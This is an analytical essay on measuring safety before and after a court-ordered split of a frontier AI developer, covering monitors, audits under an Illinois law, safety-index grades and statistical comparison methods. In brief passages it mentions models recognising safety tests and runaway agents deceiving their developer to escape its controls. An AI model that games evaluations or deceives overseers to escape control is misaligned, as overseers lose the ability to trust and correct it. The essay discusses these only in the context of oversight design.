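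A *monitoring trustee*, usually called a monitor in American orders, is an independent person who reports to the agency or court on whether the company is obeying the order. The company normally pays the monitor, but the authorities approve the choice. Most monitors know about accounts, contracts or a particular industry. One who oversaw the division of an AI developer would also need staff who could interpret test results and notice if the team testing models for biological weapons risks had lost its only virologist.

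A court can appoint a committee of experts to assess technical questions. Microsoft's settlement with the Justice Department, which replaced the failed attempt to split the company, created a committee of three software specialists. They had an office on Microsoft's campus and could read its source code, but the settlement barred the government from using their findings as evidence in court. A safety committee would be more useful if it could testify, because the judge might otherwise hear about a serious problem only from the company.

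*Transition service agreements* require the old owner to provide services that the new company can't yet supply itself. For example, Alphabet might protect DeepMind's networks for 18 months. A fixed end date is risky because DeepMind's new security team might not be ready by then. It would be safer to end the service only after outside penetration testers had tested the new team's defences.

The best-known evidence on how well such handovers work is an FTC staff study (2017) of the agency's merger remedies from 2006 to 2012. Most of these remedies required the merging companies to sell something to a competitor or a newcomer. In the 50 orders they studied most closely, the staff counted a remedy as a success if competition stayed at its pre-merger level or returned to it within two or three years.

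The FTC (2017) reported that every buyer of an ongoing business met that standard, while buyers of selected assets, such as a few products or a single factory, succeeded only about 70 percent of the time. An ongoing business comes with staff, suppliers and customers, but a buyer of selected assets has to build whatever is missing. Spinning off all of DeepMind would be more like selling an ongoing business, and dividing OpenAI's laboratory in two would be more like selling selected assets.

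Buyers' complaints were a useful warning sign. According to Arnold & Porter Kaye Scholer, a law firm that summarised the study, 78 percent of orders succeeded quickly when buyers raised no concerns about the process, compared with 56 percent when they did. Some buyers had too little time to inspect the assets, and others received too little help after the sale. The complaints may not have caused the failures, since a buyer with poor assets has more to complain about. Still, a monitor could easily ask the separated unit's safety staff every month what they were missing.

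Some critics do not accept the study's favourable conclusion. Chopra (2021), then a member of the FTC, wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* that the agency had exaggerated the success of its settlements and significantly understated how often they failed. Kwoka, in *Revisiting Structural Remedies*, found that some widely cited research on divestitures used weak methods and inconsistent standards of success, and described the actual record as considerably more mixed than many advocates believe.

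Even a perfect version of the study would have measured competition, not safety. A buyer that kept selling the same products at the same prices would count as a success even if it had dismissed its safety inspectors. The success rates therefore don't carry over to AI, but the finding about ongoing businesses is relevant because a company that lacks essential staff or equipment will probably struggle with safety too.

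### Measuring both companies on the same scale

After the split, assessors should apply the definitions they used for the original developer to both the residual unit and the separated unit. They could start with five indicators, each of which can mislead.

| Indicator | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff and computing power given to safety | People and chip-hours devoted mainly to safety | Managers can relabel ordinary research as safety work |
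| Days of testing before release | Days from the finished model to its release, and the hours testers worked | Testers may sit idle, or the company may change the model after the tests |
| Time taken to fix reported faults | Median days from a report to a confirmed repair, by severity | Staff can fix easy faults first and leave dangerous ones open |
| Results of outside tests | How often a model helps with dangerous requests, and how often hired attackers get in | Models may recognise a test, and developers may train for it |
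| Serious incidents per unit of activity | Incidents per training run, or per million hours of agents' work | A company that looks less carefully records fewer incidents |

A split can change the first indicator, the share of employees who work on safety, even if nobody changes jobs. Suppose 250 of a developer's 5,000 employees, or 5 percent, work on safety. If a new company splits off with 1,000 employees, including 100 of the safety staff, its share is 10 percent, and the original company's share falls to 3.75 percent. The new company appears to have doubled its safety effort and the original company to have cut its effort by a quarter, but the same 250 people are doing the same work. Assessors should publish the combined number of safety staff alongside the shares, and say how many of them have rare skills.

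The median time to fix faults can also mislead. If a company receives ten reports, repairs six in five days each and ignores the other four for a year, the median for completed repairs is still five days. Publishing the age of the oldest unrepaired dangerous fault would reveal the neglect.

Incident rates are the hardest to interpret. In an invented example, a developer had 10 serious incidents in 100 training runs in the year before it was split.

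| | Training runs | Serious incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer, year before | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Residual unit, year after | 60 | 4 | 6.7% |
| Separated unit, year after | 60 | 8 | 13.3% |
| Both units together, year after | 120 | 12 | 10% |

The combined incident rate hasn't changed, even though the residual unit could truthfully announce that it had cut its own rate by a third. The residual unit's rate may have fallen only because it handed its most dangerous projects to the separated unit. The total has risen from 10 incidents to 12 because the two companies together train more models than the original company did. The combined rate is a better guide to how careful the two companies are, and the total to the danger they pose to everyone else.

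The difference between the two companies may also be due to luck. If each training run still had a 10 percent chance of an incident, a company with 60 runs would have four or fewer incidents about 27 percent of the time and eight or more about 25 percent of the time. Assessors would need several years of similar results to be confident that one company was safer than the other.

### What ratings and audits can add

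Outsiders already rate the main developers twice a year. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks, uses 37 indicators in six areas to grade nine companies. For the summer edition, the institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven independent experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

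| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |

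Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous abilities and outsiders' access to models before release. Current harms covers benchmark results, user privacy, past incidents and military use. Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, and no company scored above a D+ in this area. The other areas mostly cover what companies promise, how they are governed and what they publish.

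The index could provide a rough baseline for a split at no cost to the government, since the Future of Life Institute has graded most of these companies on largely the same indicators in earlier editions. It is much less suited to judging the handover. The institute can't verify companies' claims, and it doesn't grade spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it. A separated unit could copy its parent's safety framework on its first day and earn a similar grade for it without having the staff to carry it out. The unit could also lose marks for information sharing just because it hadn't yet signed the same voluntary agreements as its parent.

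The summer grades also came too early to reflect the July attack on Hugging Face, so assessors who used only the index would have missed it until the next edition.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, will require independent audits of large AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to do so. The act applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting revenue from companies under the same control.

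From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer has to show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents that the public sees only in part. The developer can impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents at the developer's offices without taking notes.

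The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real power. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. After a split, the assessment of internal controls may be the most useful part, because it could show that the separated unit had given an important duty to someone with no authority to stop a release.

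An audit would check compliance with the law, which lets each developer write its own safety framework, so it would not show whether a model was safe. Suppose one successor promises to test every model for 60 days and manages only 50, while the other promises "appropriate" testing and tests for 20. Only the first might have a deviation to explain, even though it tested for longer. Assessors should therefore compare what the two frameworks require before they compare the audit results.

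A split could also take a company out of the law's reach. If a developer spun off a research laboratory with $400 million in revenue, and no one controlled both companies, the laboratory wouldn't need an audit, however capable its models were. A breakup order could close this gap by requiring audits of both companies whatever their size. Illinois will at least learn of some ownership changes, because from 2027 developers must file a disclosure statement and renew it whenever a frontier model changes owners.

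The law won't give outside researchers the incident counts they need, either. Developers have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymous totals, starting by January 2029. The law's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. An attack by runaway agents that injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage would generally count only if the agents had deceived their developer to escape its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

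The penalties are too small to change a large developer's behavior. The maximum penalty for a repeated violation is $3 million, which Anthropic earned about every 23 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to be qualified to do the audits at first, because financial auditors tend to lack AI expertise and AI researchers tend to lack experience with formal audits. If a government split a developer in 2028, another company would be looking for one of these auditors.

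### Comparing the result with developers that weren't split

Better tools or new laws might reduce incidents at every developer in the years after a split. Economists often remove such shared trends using *difference-in-differences*, which Hausman used to compare nuclear reactors. They measure the change at companies affected by an event, then subtract the change over the same period at similar, unaffected companies.

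Suppose that in the earlier example, the incident rate at developers that stayed whole fell from 12 to 9 percent.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided developer (both successors together) | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Developers that weren't split | 12% | 9% | −3 points |
| Difference in differences | | | +3 points |

The calculation is (10 − 10) − (9 − 12) = 3. The combined rate at the divided developer stayed at 10% while the rate at the undivided companies fell from 12% to 9%, so the split appears to have prevented an improvement of three percentage points. The residual unit's rate fell by 3.3 points, only slightly more than the rate at the undivided companies.

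This estimate is right only if, without the split, the divided developer would have followed the same trend as the others. Assessors can check whether the trends matched before the split, but not whether they would have kept matching without it. Several features of AI make the method weaker than it was for reactors.

There are too few developers for a reliable statistical comparison. Hausman could compare dozens of reactors that changed owners with dozens that didn't, but the United States has only about five well-known frontier developers. If a government split one of the five and this had no effect, the divided company would still have a one in five chance of showing the largest improvement. Researchers usually want a result that luck would produce less than 5 percent of the time, and a comparison of five companies' rankings can't meet that standard.

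Models also change quickly. An agent that works for three days has more chances to do damage than one that works for an hour, so incidents per training run could rise even at a company that had become more careful. Assessors could keep the last model from before the split and run the same outside tests on it every year. If its results changed, they would know the tests had changed. This would help them compare models, but it wouldn't make a training run in 2030 equivalent to one in 2027.

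Disasters are too rare for counting them to show how safe a company is. If five developers each went two years without a catastrophe, the risk at each could still be as high as 26 percent a year by the usual 95 percent standard. At that level of risk, there would be about a 5 percent chance of all five avoiding a catastrophe for two years. Assessors therefore have to rely on smaller incidents, which may have different causes from disasters.

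Companies that detect more of their incidents can look less safe. In the example, recorded incidents rose from 10 to 12, but the real number may have fallen by a quarter, if the original developer had 20 incidents and noticed half of them while its successors had 15 and noticed 80 percent. Assessors could estimate the share of incidents a company notices by planting harmless faults, such as a fake password that an agent shouldn't touch, and counting how many its staff find. Dividing the recorded incidents by that share gives an estimate of the real number.

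Governments are also most likely to split a company after a scandal. If a developer usually has 10 incidents a year and the government splits it after a year with 20, a return to 10 would make the split look successful, even though the bad year may have been partly bad luck. The scandal would probably also have led the company to hire more safety staff before the split took effect. Measuring several years before the scandal would help account for the bad luck but not for the extra staff.

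The remaining companies may not be a fair comparison either, because a split can affect them. They might hire the divided company's staff, or cut their own testing to compete with two new rivals. If the split made these companies more careless, difference-in-differences would make the two successors look better than they were. Assessors should also track total incidents across the industry, although many other things affect that number.

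Comparing a company's safety grades before and after a merger can be misleading. xAI became part of SpaceX in early 2026, and its grade in the safety index fell from D in the winter 2025 edition to F in the summer edition. Over the same period, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept their overall grades, OpenAI slipped from C+ to C, and Meta rose from D to D+. xAI failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time, and the summer edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use. xAI's lower grade might reflect worse practices under SpaceX, the missing survey response or the new indicators, and with only one such merger, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

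Because the statistics may stay unclear for years, a breakup order should state in advance which early signs would lead the judge to step in. For example, the judge could stop further staff transfers if either company went more than two weeks without a qualified person in charge of a major hazard, or left a dangerous fault open for more than 90 days. Both signs are easy to check within months, and neither company could redefine them after seeing the results.
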